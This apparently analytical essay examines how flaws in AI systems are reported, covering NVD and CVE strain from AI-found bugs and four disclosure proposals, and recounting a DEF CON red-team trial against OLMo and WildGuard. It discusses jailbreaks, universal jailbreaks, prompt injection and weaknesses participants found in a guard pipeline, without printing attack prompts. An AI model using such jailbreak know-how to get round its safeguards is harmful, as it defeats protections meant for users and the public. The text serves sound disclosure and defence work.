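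Applications that use a model over the internet share its flaws, and when the developer fixes the model, they all get the fix at once. But the fixed model may also refuse requests it used to answer, as Fable 5 did after Anthropic added a classifier. An application's maker might not learn of the flaw until customers complain about the new refusals.

Shared training data is harder to trace. Two companies that trained models on the same poisoned web pages may have no dealings with each other, so neither would think to warn the other. This gap is serious if Alhajjar and colleagues are right about the risks of training data. Longpre and colleagues leave all three kinds of inheritance to future work. A finder who traces a fault to a company in the middle of the chain may have nobody to tell, since most suppliers of machine-learning platforms have no reporting channel.

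### Where the effort goes

The institutions that handle conventional bugs are much larger than those that handle AI flaws, and AI has added to their workload. NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE record in its National Vulnerability Database on 15 April 2026, after submissions in the first three months of the year were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference the same day that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

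NIST now gives priority to bugs with the greatest potential for widespread impact, as it has always done for bugs that attackers are known to exploit. It labels the rest "Lowest Priority" and has moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It concedes that the criteria may miss some serious bugs and lets users ask by e-mail for a particular record. An AI flaw can therefore be accepted as a vulnerability, get a CVE ID and still enter the database without NIST's list of affected products. A flaw like the leaked system prompt in OpsTree REMS, which is rated medium severity and affects a little-known product, might have to wait for that list. Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, reported that NIST asked in August for ideas on adapting the database to AI-powered research.

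AI companies create a growing share of the repair work by finding software flaws. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 serious CVEs from notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its Mythos model. By 2 November, Anthropic had recorded 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the projects' maintainers, some without outside review, and knew of patches for only 629.

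Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the usual wait before publication from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the others. Maintainers who already had too many reports will have less time for each. The US government has set up Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

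The CVE Program's pilot for AI companies is another response to the volume. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who manages vulnerability coordination at CISA, had said in April that AI companies "should be better represented" in the programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Under the pilot's rules, a participating company may not assign an ID to a flaw if the product's supplier is itself a CNA. Otherwise, it may assign one after 72 hours if no other CNA has. It should propose a fix where feasible, and it must identify the product by pointing to a repository or download. That last rule suits an open-source library but not an assistant that runs only on its developer's servers.

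The pilot gives AI companies more duties than ordinary CNAs have and no added privileges. CVE Program minutes show that the CVE Board confirmed on 5 August that the pilot changes none of the existing rules. The CVE Program also recorded that the Board asked a small group two weeks later to look at scope, duplicate findings and credit. An AI company could spend six months assigning CVE numbers to other people's bugs while refusing, as OpenAI does, to assign them to any misbehaviour of its own models. This would be consistent with the CVE definition, which plainly covers a buffer overflow in a library but may not cover a jailbreak.

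The July forum had the same emphasis. According to the CVE Program's notes, nearly half of those polled worked on receiving and validating reports, and 44% on assigning or publishing CVE IDs. Some described a tenfold or greater increase in reports. They named triage as the main bottleneck. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security was calmer in his talk, "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", arguing that the CVE list exists to name bugs and that only a small fraction of them need urgent action. Participants said little about flaws in AI systems themselves, but this is weak evidence of their views because the organisers had called the meeting to discuss bugs that AI finds.

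Higher volume has already affected how people use CVE IDs. One CNA had begun to put several vulnerabilities into a single record, partly to save effort. The CVE Program says the Board started work on 2 September to make one ID per vulnerability a requirement rather than a recommendation. The same people seem unlikely to have taken on a large new class of AI flaws that year.

### Boundary work and the burden of triage

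The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" in 1983 for the way scientists distinguish science from other activities to gain authority and resources or protect their independence. They may draw the line differently against different rivals. Gieryn's example was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who, when arguing against religious authority, stressed that science was useful, but when distinguishing science from engineering, stressed that it was theoretical.

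DeepSeek's objection to the word "vulnerability" in its reply to CERT/CC looks like small-scale boundary work. The dispute changed the public record but not the model. A CVE Board member's warning that outside organisations might settle the scope of CVE for AI may also be boundary work, since it concerned who had the authority to decide. But the member also feared inconsistency, which is a practical problem for any list meant to give each bug one name.

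In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classification systems, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star describe how records make some kinds of work visible and leave others out. In one case, a group of nurses drew up a detailed classification of nursing tasks because hospital records included little of this work. The nurses hoped for recognition, but the same detail could help managers monitor them.

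NIST could justify its new rules with figures on the growth in CVE submissions. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for jailbreaks or unfair rankings, because the reports are scattered among private inboxes, bounty programmes and feedback functions. A manager who wants more staff to handle these reports therefore has less evidence of the need. Developers also have a reason not to publish them, since a developer that published every jailbreak reported to it would look less safe than a rival that published none.

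A simpler explanation for narrow categories is that they keep triage manageable. Outside firms have reviewed only about a sixth of Anthropic's possible bugs, even though a reviewer can usually run a test to see whether a bug is real. A security team that accepted every objectionable chatbot answer would have a longer queue and vaguer criteria. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine, which sensibly saves reviewers' time.

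This explanation accounts for most of the exclusions without appealing to sociology. It fits the reasons suppliers most often give, such as a lack of demonstrated impact or poor reproducibility. It also fits the private biology bounties, where OpenAI and Anthropic accept jailbreaks because they have already limited who may submit them and which harms count.

The need to triage reports does not explain what happens to them after validation. Anthropic forbids bounty participants to disclose a jailbreak even after it has resolved the problem, which saves reviewers no time. Forwarding a confirmed flaw to other affected developers would also take little effort compared with finding and checking it. Longpre and colleagues say competition makes developers reluctant to do so.

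## Proposals for a wider reporting system

If developers will not forward reports to their competitors, somebody else has to, or the finder needs an easier way to reach all the developers. Four proposals from 2024 to 2026 address this problem or a related one, that some flaws are not accepted by any channel. Cattell and colleagues want a parallel process for flaws that the CVE definition leaves out. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would keep CVE for security and start a second list for safety hazards. Longpre and colleagues have built FLARE-AI, a form that can send one report to many recipients. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. The main field test of these ideas took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas.

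### Holding developers to their own claims

Cattell and colleagues call their process coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". This definition is narrower than Longpre and colleagues' because it depends on what the developer has written down.

Developers would state a system's intent and scope in its model card, a document published with a model to describe its uses and limits. The *intent* is the system's purpose, preferably stated with figures. For example, the maker of a malware detector might promise that it will flag only one harmless file in a thousand and miss only one malicious file in ten. The *scope* excludes known problems that the developer cannot or will not fix within the next year. A developer might state that a language model has no protections, so prompt injections are out of scope.

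A reporter submits inputs and outputs and argues that they contradict the card. The developer checks whether the examples support the argument and whether the card covers the behaviour. It can reject the report if the examples are statistically unrepresentative. The reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the developer does not want to show the reporter. Accepted flaws go on a list called Common Flaws and Exposures (CFE), modelled on CVE. The system would keep the examples and run them again on later versions of the model to check whether the flaw has returned. This would be useful for chatbots that change without a new version number.

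This definition is weak when a developer promises little, because reporters then have little to contradict. Cattell and colleagues concede that the card for Mistral, a base model meant for other companies to adapt, is too sparse for their process. McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) go further in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, arguing that language models cannot be flawed under this definition because their cards list properties such as test scores without stating what the models are for. If the card for the open-weight hiring model does not mention hiring, its developer can reply that the model was never intended to rank applicants.

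Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, that purpose becomes part of the model's intent and scope, even if the developer never mentioned it. The panel could also recommend publishing a harmful flaw that remains out of scope. The clause would make it harder for a developer to ignore a popular use, but the proposal doesn't set the threshold, which would be a percentage of users or a number of deployments. Uses are also hard to count when people run a model on their own computers. The clause is meant for uses that a developer has overlooked, and would do less about protections that a developer has openly declined to provide.

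Even a clear promise of fairness can be disputed. Cattell and colleagues consider a supposedly unbiased hiring model whose choices do not exactly match the make-up of the population. If the card allows no margin of error, any difference breaks the promise, but the panel might still reject the report if the difference was within industry standards. To avoid this dispute, a developer would have to say in advance how much unfairness it considers acceptable, and few companies would want to publish that.

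### The trial on OLMo

AI Village, which organises AI events at DEF CON, tested flaw reporting at its Generative Red Team 2 event. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, combined with WildGuard, a model that detects harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants produced 200 flaw reports in two days and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

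The organisers avoided the problem of sparse cards by writing a card with deliberately unachievable claims. According to the card, OLMo would support all common uses of a language model and WildGuard would prevent harmful ones. This gave participants plenty to challenge. But a company selling a model has good reasons not to write such a card, so the trial provides little evidence of how the process would work with a cautious developer.

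Staff from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, acted as the vendor and judged the reports. AI Village's *Rubric* told them to consider whether a report described a violation of the card, whether published tests already covered the behaviour, and whether the data supported the argument. An ideal report had sound evidence of a violation that the existing tests had missed. The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not submit only the attempts that had worked.

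McGregor and colleagues compare judging a report to a small peer review. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the participant had found one example of a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic. Security researchers are used to proving a vulnerability with a single working attack. But McGregor, Anoke and Judd point out that a language model that correctly refuses 99% of the prompts inviting a toxic answer will still produce billions of toxic answers, and each prompt that produces one could count as a separate vulnerability.

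The panel paid $500 for systematic evidence, but during the first day it added a $50 prize for interesting single prompts so that participants would not give up. People then submitted so many individual jailbreaks that the panel stopped paying for them by the end of the day. Both the original standard and the later change frustrated one security engineer. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to demonstrate general failures and eventually earned $2,350, including a $1,000 prize for the greatest body of work. Hackers can evidently learn to write this kind of report, but he could talk to the judges in person, and an online programme could not give every reporter that much attention.

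Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the card's broad claims implied OLMo could give legal advice. The model readily gave such advice, and some of it was wrong or invented. Dustin Farley, who also took part, recalls that a report on legal advice won the prize for best single report. In response, the panel changed the card to exclude legal advice, but the model's behavior did not change.

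McGregor and colleagues say this change makes responsible users much less likely to repeat two earlier incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing invented cases. That seems optimistic, since a lawyer would have to read the model card first. The episode also exposes a loophole in coordinated flaw disclosure, because a developer can resolve a flaw by promising less. After the change, the panel could have rejected an identical report as out of scope.

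It was also hard to decide which component was at fault in the trial. While processing reports, the panel discovered that the event's set-up was more permissive than intended. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, although it could have guaranteed a refusal. Many participants had therefore found weaknesses in the connection between the two models, a part of the system they could not see. McGregor and colleagues conclude that a card has to document the whole system.

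Independent adjudication seems to have gone untested at the event. Cattell and colleagues had planned for independent experts to settle disputes there, and Longpre and colleagues later wrote that an independent panel had done so. But McGregor and colleagues describe only the vendor's panel, assisted by volunteers who took the participants' side and helped them improve their reports. In AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, the vendor's panel calls itself the "first line adjudicators". There is therefore little evidence on whether outsiders could overrule an unwilling developer, though that power is what most distinguishes the proposal from an ordinary bug bounty. The published assessment also came from people with a stake in the result, including the panel's staff and Cattell, who founded AI Village.

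*We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, a later and less favourable essay by an organiser of the event, argues that taking reports against a documented "contract" does not scale if each company handles them by hand. For instance, a report may reveal that a published test has missed a whole class of malicious code. The test and the card then need to change, but the model may not need to. The essay proposes a shared list of uses and restrictions, each tied to standard tests. Developers would tick the ones they support, and the ticks would generate the card. A developer could still promise very little, but customers would see which items it had left unticked.

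According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, organizers of its second event had assumed that the tests behind the model card were accurate, but faulty tests turned out to give false assurance. AI Village therefore planned a third event that would pay people for finding errors and gaps in the tests.

### A second list for safety hazards

Sidhpurwala and colleagues borrow much of this process but apply it only to safety. Security flaws in AI systems would continue to get CVE IDs, and a new, neutral committee would assign CFE numbers to safety hazards. Their definition of a safety hazard is narrower than the one used in safety engineering because it covers only behaviour outside a model's intent and scope. It is almost the same as Cattell and colleagues' definition of a flaw, and it includes biased decisions among the possible results.

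A finder would first report a hazard to the model's maker. If the maker agreed, it could ask the committee for a number, publish a safety advisory and point to the public record. If it refused, the finder could go to a panel like the one that Cattell and colleagues propose. Sidhpurwala and colleagues say that the committee and the panel should be neutral, or have good representation from major vendors and reporters, or both. A panel that included several developers could be representative without being neutral, because those developers might hesitate to recognise a kind of unfairness that their own models shared.

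The unfair ranking would get a public number under this scheme, and employers might hear about it. Software suppliers already use a format called VEX to tell customers whether a known vulnerability affects a particular product. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest an equivalent for hazards, HEX, which would list a model as affected, unaffected, fixed or under investigation, and give a reason. One of their sample reasons is that the customer's use of the model was never approved. If the model card excludes hiring, the maker will probably close the report as invalid, so the outcome again depends on what the maker promised.

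The universal jailbreak is harder to classify, because Sidhpurwala and colleagues define confidentiality more broadly than usual. They say a model loses confidentiality when it reveals something it should not, according to its documentation. This includes output that could cause widespread damage and is not generally available on the internet. A jailbreak that extracted an unpublished recipe for a nerve agent would therefore be a security vulnerability and could get a CVE ID. If the same jailbreak produced racist abuse, that would be a safety hazard with a CFE number.

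This distinction would be difficult to apply. Language models learn largely from public text, so much of the danger comes from how they select, combine and explain information that is already public. A reviewer would have to search for each piece before deciding which list the jailbreak belonged on. The CVE rules also don't address whether dangerous knowledge counts as confidential, so a CNA could decide that it doesn't.

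Sidhpurwala and colleagues acknowledge that people who find flaws often cannot tell a security flaw from a safety hazard. They suggest that the two reporting forms may need to share enough fields for the model's maker to sort the reports. The two lists would then need something close to a single place to submit reports, which FLARE-AI tries to provide.

### One form with many recipients

FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw and incident, a policy that Longpre and colleagues carried over from their 2025 paper on disclosure by outside researchers. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

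- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve real or synthetic sexual images of children?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the material. The answers to the other two questions sort all other flaws into four types. A flaw that has caused harm is a security incident if an attacker could use it and a real-world incident if not. A flaw that has not yet caused harm is a vulnerability if an attacker could use it and a hazard if not.

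The reporter does not have to know any of these terms, and the form shows only the questions that fit the type. Someone reporting the unfair ranking, for example, does not have to describe an attacker's tactics. Six fields are required, and a reporter can fill in up to 30. When the reporter selects the affected AI system, the form displays the developer's relevant policies and lists suggested recipients. These might include CERT/CC for a vulnerability or the AI Incident Database for a harm that has already happened.

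The result is a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information, such as the name of the model or the company that made it. The labels allow software to interpret the report and convert it into the forms that CERT/CC or AVID use. The reporter can download the file and send it privately, or let FLARE-AI deliver it to the selected organisations.

The sorting questions are simple, but they can still lead reporters to misclassify a flaw. An employer who wanted to exclude an ethnic group could deliberately choose the unfair model, so a careful reporter might answer yes to the question about bad intent and turn a hazard into a vulnerability. The sample report that Longpre and colleagues publish is also ambiguous. It describes a researcher's test that extracted part of a model's weights through OpenAI's programming interface, but it is marked as having caused real-world harm. It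 also lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, although the description says the weights came from two other models. Recipients will therefore still have to check how reporters have classified their findings.

Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of the form with security researchers, who used it to report real flaws they had found before. In these sessions, some terms proved ambiguous, people needed an "unknown" option when they could not identify a model, and uploaded files had no space for an explanation. Other experts objected to a single scale for severity, because flattery or subtle misinformation may do little harm to one user but a lot to society. The designers revised the form in response, and it now asks separately about severity for the individual and for society.

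The sessions helped improve the form, but they did not measure whether people report more flaws with it, whether developers sort the reports faster, or whether anyone fixes more of the flaws. Longpre and colleagues leave those questions to future research. The participants already knew how to find and describe a flaw, so their experience may not predict how an ordinary user would manage.

FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it opened to the public on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that without such a system, a researcher who finds a flaw shared by many AI systems might spend a day or more filling in forms for a dozen organisations. But at launch, FLARE-AI delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For others, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to download.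 A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave said it routed submissions directly into CERT/CC's process, but that the project was at an early stage and depended on developers' willingness to engage.

FLARE-AI also does not prepare submissions for regulators such as the EU's AI Office, so a company legally required to report a serious incident must still do so separately.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

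Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that would assess reports as well as pass them on. It would accept jailbreaks all year round from researchers whose identities it had checked. It would grade each one against a standard rubric, with outside specialists judging whether the model's answers were really dangerous. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix.

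After the embargo, the researcher could publish their findings and receive a bounty paid for by the participating developers. The clearinghouse would also publish figures for each model, including how often people found jailbreaks, how serious they were and how long the developer took to fix them. Those figures would be new to customers, who can compare developers' claims about their safeguards but have no independent record of how quickly each company fixes them.

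The grading would be more independent than it is now, but not fully. All the leading developers would contribute to the rubric and fund the bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not say who would pay for the staff. If developers paid for the staff too, a developer that disliked its grades could threaten to withdraw. CERT/CC, the model for the clearinghouse, belongs to a university and does not depend on the suppliers whose bugs it handles.

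They also propose steps that developers could take without waiting for a new institution. A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own models could publish its rubric and let an independent expert hear appeals. Senior management would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the developer would publish the number of such decisions. A developer could still grade unfairly, but there would be some evidence of it.

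Companies may already share some of this information privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, has arranged an agreement for exchanging it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to say publicly how much they use the agreement.

### The four designs compared

| | Coordinated flaw disclosure | Separate hazard list | FLARE-AI | Clearinghouse |
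|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it admits | Behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope | Vulnerabilities (CVE) and safety hazards (CFE) | All flaws and incidents, except sexual images of children | Jailbreaks |
| Who decides | The developer, then an independent panel | The developer, then the CVE Program or a panel | Each recipient | The clearinghouse, using a rubric that developers help to write |
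| Who pays | No funder named | No funder named | No funder named; the software is open source | Developers pay the bounties; other costs are left open |
| Universal jailbreak | A flaw in each model whose card promises protection | A CVE ID or a CFE number, depending on the answers | One vulnerability report to all selected developers | One grade, and simultaneous notice to all affected developers |
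| Unfair ranking | A flaw if the card promises fairness, or if hiring becomes a common use | A CFE number, unless the card excludes hiring | A hazard or incident report to the developer and public databases | Not covered |

Of these proposals, the clearinghouse would do the most to address the universal jailbreak. Under coordinated flaw disclosure, the same prompt could be a flaw in one company's chatbot and acceptable behaviour in another's, so the finder would have to argue each case on the basis of a different model card. FLARE-AI would spare the finder this repetition, but Google could still reply that jailbreaks are outside the scope of its reward programme.

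The clearinghouse offers nothing for the unfair ranking. FLARE-AI would at least send the report to the developer and add it to a public database, where an employer might find it. Only the two schemes with a panel let the finder appeal if the developer denies that anything is wrong, and both depend on a card detailed enough to support an argument.

The designs are compatible. FLARE-AI, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave call a first step towards a clearinghouse, could supply reports either to a clearinghouse or to a committee that issued CFE numbers. But no combination of the designs would oblige a developer to take part. CVE partly solves this problem because another CNA can assign a number to a flaw when the supplier refuses. A hazard committee could do the same for downloadable models, which anyone can test. For a hosted chatbot, the committee would often need the developer's data to tell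 a systematic flaw from an unlucky sample.

### Overload and disputed standards

Easier reporting would bring more reports, many of them poor. Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024) noted that the flaws people send to AI companies are often hard to exploit at scale, such as those that depend on a group of questions few others would guess. AI Village worried that one weekend's entries would overwhelm it. FLARE-AI could make this problem worse, because the sender fills in only one form while each recipient still has to read the report.

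Supporters reply that better-structured reports take less time to judge. Cattell and colleagues would have software confirm that the submitted examples produce the stated outputs before anyone reads the argument. McGregor and colleagues recommend ranking reporters by their past record, as Bugcrowd does, after spot checks at the trial found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. A researcher consulted on FLARE-AI suggested software that recognises near-identical reports even when the prompts differ slightly. These measures would probably filter out many of the worthless reports. They would help less with plausible reports that need an expert to judge them, and ranking by past record would disadvantage a teacher or nurse who reports a flaw only once.

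McGregor and colleagues had legal specialists available at the trial and still expect a public programme to need more varied expertise. If a developer cannot judge reports about some use of its model, they advise it to consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. This is better than the change to OLMo's card, which altered only the document, because the training also changes how the model behaves. But applied widely, the advice would also remove useful services because a company had not hired anyone to check them.

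People will also disagree about what counts as bad behaviour. At DEF CON, the panel found that some answers were harmful only if the user meant harm, and that a picture of a religious figure might be illegal in one country and celebrated in another. Cattell and colleagues add that a model may be unable to meet all the promises made about it at once. For example, if one political group breaks a rule against abuse far more often than another, a moderation system that enforces the rule evenly will look politically biased.

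Each design handles this differently. Coordinated flaw disclosure avoids a universal standard by judging a model against its developer's claims, although people will then argue about what developers ought to claim. Longpre and colleagues concede that their categories reflect particular views of risk, so they let other organisations replace the categories and leave each recipient to judge the report. The clearinghouse mostly avoids the problem by concentrating on severe misuse, such as using a chatbot to help build a chemical weapon, where there is more agreement. That focus makes the clearinghouse easier to set up, but it also means the clearinghouse would not help the rejected job applicants.

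### Leaks and liability

A system that collects working jailbreaks is an attractive target for thieves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this but say FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, so there is no single collection to steal. The reporter controls who receives a copy, and incident databases would get only the public part of a report, while developers would get the technical details. Yet the design lets recipients retrieve and filter reports, which seems to require storing them somewhere. Sending a report to a dozen organisations also creates a dozen copies, any of which could leak.

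The clearinghouse would need a central store, partly because Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to host shared examples for training developers' filters. As safeguards, they propose identity checks, a limited embargo and narrower confidentiality agreements. They also argue that jailbreaks already leak, since researchers who dislike the existing agreements post them on social media. This is a fair reply for jailbreaks that people would otherwise publish, but it is weaker for the most dangerous ones, which a responsible finder would have kept quiet and which would instead be stored with all the others.

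A better form cannot protect a finder whose testing breaks a developer's terms of use and falls outside that developer's safe harbour. McGregor and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues all call for legal protection for good-faith testing, which would have to come from developers or lawmakers. Until then, a finder who uses FLARE-AI to notify twelve companies may be admitting a breach of terms to all of them. The form makes contact details optional, which reduces this risk but makes it harder for a developer to ask the finder questions.

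Developers' fear of lawsuits is another obstacle. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that the clearinghouse would also benefit developers, who would hear of more flaws before an accident and face less embarrassment from surprise disclosures. Those benefits are real, but the legal risk remains. A dated, severity-graded notice from an independent body would be much better evidence for a plaintiff than an unanswered email from a stranger. This gives developers less reason to join voluntarily, especially those with the most to fear from such evidence.

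Legislators could reduce that fear by limiting liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm caused with advanced AI. Anthropic lobbied against it, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI withdrew some of its support after a public backlash. A limit that broad might make companies more willing to acknowledge reports, but it would weaken one of their main reasons to act on them. A narrower law could stop plaintiffs from using receipt of a report alone as evidence of negligence, while leaving developers fully liable if they ignored a credible warning.
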